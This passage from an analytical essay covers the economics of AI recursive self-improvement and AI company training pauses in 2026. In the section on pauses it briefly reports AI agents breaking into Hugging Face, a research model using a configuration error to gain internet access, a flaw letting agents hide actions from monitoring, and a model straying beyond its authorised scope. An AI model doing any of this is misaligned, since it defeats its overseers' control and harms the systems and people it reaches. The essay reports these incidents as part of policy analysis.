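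Whitfill and Wu also show that if labour cannot replace computing power, a runaway acceleration based on software alone is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as methods improve, which they consider fairly implausible. If labour can replace computing power, such an acceleration is at least possible.

Their data cannot show which of the two versions is right. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption fixes in advance the number of near-full-size experiments, which the second version is meant to measure. The assumed ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

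People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks, some done by AI and others by people, in which a shortage of work on one task holds back the rest. In this model, cheaper AI systems help only with the tasks they can already do. More capable systems also reduce the share of tasks that only people can do, which matters more if people are the bottleneck.

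### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, gives a test for when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In its simplest form, the test is whether the product of three numbers is above 1.

- The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year.
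- The second is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The third is how strongly better methods raise the index. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.

With those values, each extra point has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. The evidence so far suggests less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is:

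ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 9% per point

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it was getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. It uses the older estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, but newer estimates are higher. The table shows the threshold for two of the newer estimates, with everything else unchanged.

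| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% |

If Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold is right, the reported 9% would be enough. But the estimate of the return comes from dividing one growth rate by another, and that shortcut gave an answer almost three times too high for Stockfish. If the return here is overestimated by as much, the threshold would be higher.

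The paper also predates METR's investigation of Anthropic, whose staff were by then reporting a twelvefold productivity gain. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is about 15.5% per point, almost exactly the original threshold. But the staff were using newer models than Opus 4.8, so the gain per point was probably smaller, and METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how it divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

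Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an acceleration could also remain narrow, with AI improving rapidly at tasks that are easy to check, including parts of AI research, but more slowly at other work. They add that politics could slow AI development. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

How companies share their results could also matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that a whole field can amplify its own progress even if no single organisation does. Suppose each improvement helps the company that made it to produce another 0.7 of an improvement. On its own, the company gets 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34, and the process dies out. If each improvement also produces 0.4 of an improvement at a rival, and the rival's improvements have the same two effects, every round is 1.1 times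 as large as the last. If the field is close to the point where rounds start to grow, greater secrecy could prevent that growth and delay AGI by more than a few months.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

Companies can also choose to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

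In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws this exposed, and resumed training on 1 October. Further pauses are quite possible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

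OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that the company had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November. Customers therefore waited less than two months for a newer model.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing the initial training of its next model from November to at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety, security and related work, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost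 time.

The delay is short compared with the recent acceleration. At the 1.9-fold pace METR estimated, Anthropic gains almost 11 months on its old trend every year, and stopping completely for six weeks would cancel less than three of those months.

Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two", but the companies' pauses up to early December lasted only weeks, mostly covered only part of the work, and did not stop their rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on a site that reposts news, says Google had released four new models since mid-October. It also reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

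Those gaps limit how long one company can delay AGI by stopping. If the leader stops for two years and its closest rival is three months behind, the rival builds AGI three months later than the leader would have. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers could take the lead within about a year. The delay might be longer in practice, because laboratories progress faster when they have a leader to follow.

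Companies may also stop slowing down when it no longer suits them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubted in September that safety was the main reason for the calls to slow down. Lotz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, which is one reason Amodei wants a law.

The law he proposes would include a speed limit on AI research by AI. Anthropic has already adopted an experimental version. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on its successors. According to Freedom Bunker, the proposed legal minimum is 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. In the simple model, these waits add to *S*, so money cannot shorten them. If AGI needs six more models that advance the frontier, Anthropic's rule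 would add 12 weeks and the legal one roughly 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could continue research with older models during each wait.

A legal speed limit could therefore provide something like the extra year Amodei wants, if Congress passed it and Chinese developers did not use the time to catch up. On the day Amodei published his proposal, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has also suggested that companies publish how well their models predict text, as a common measure of progress. This could help outsiders see whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, though it would miss improvements from later training. These proposals make a coordinated slowdown more likely than it was in the summer, but they have not yet moved the date by more than a few weeks.
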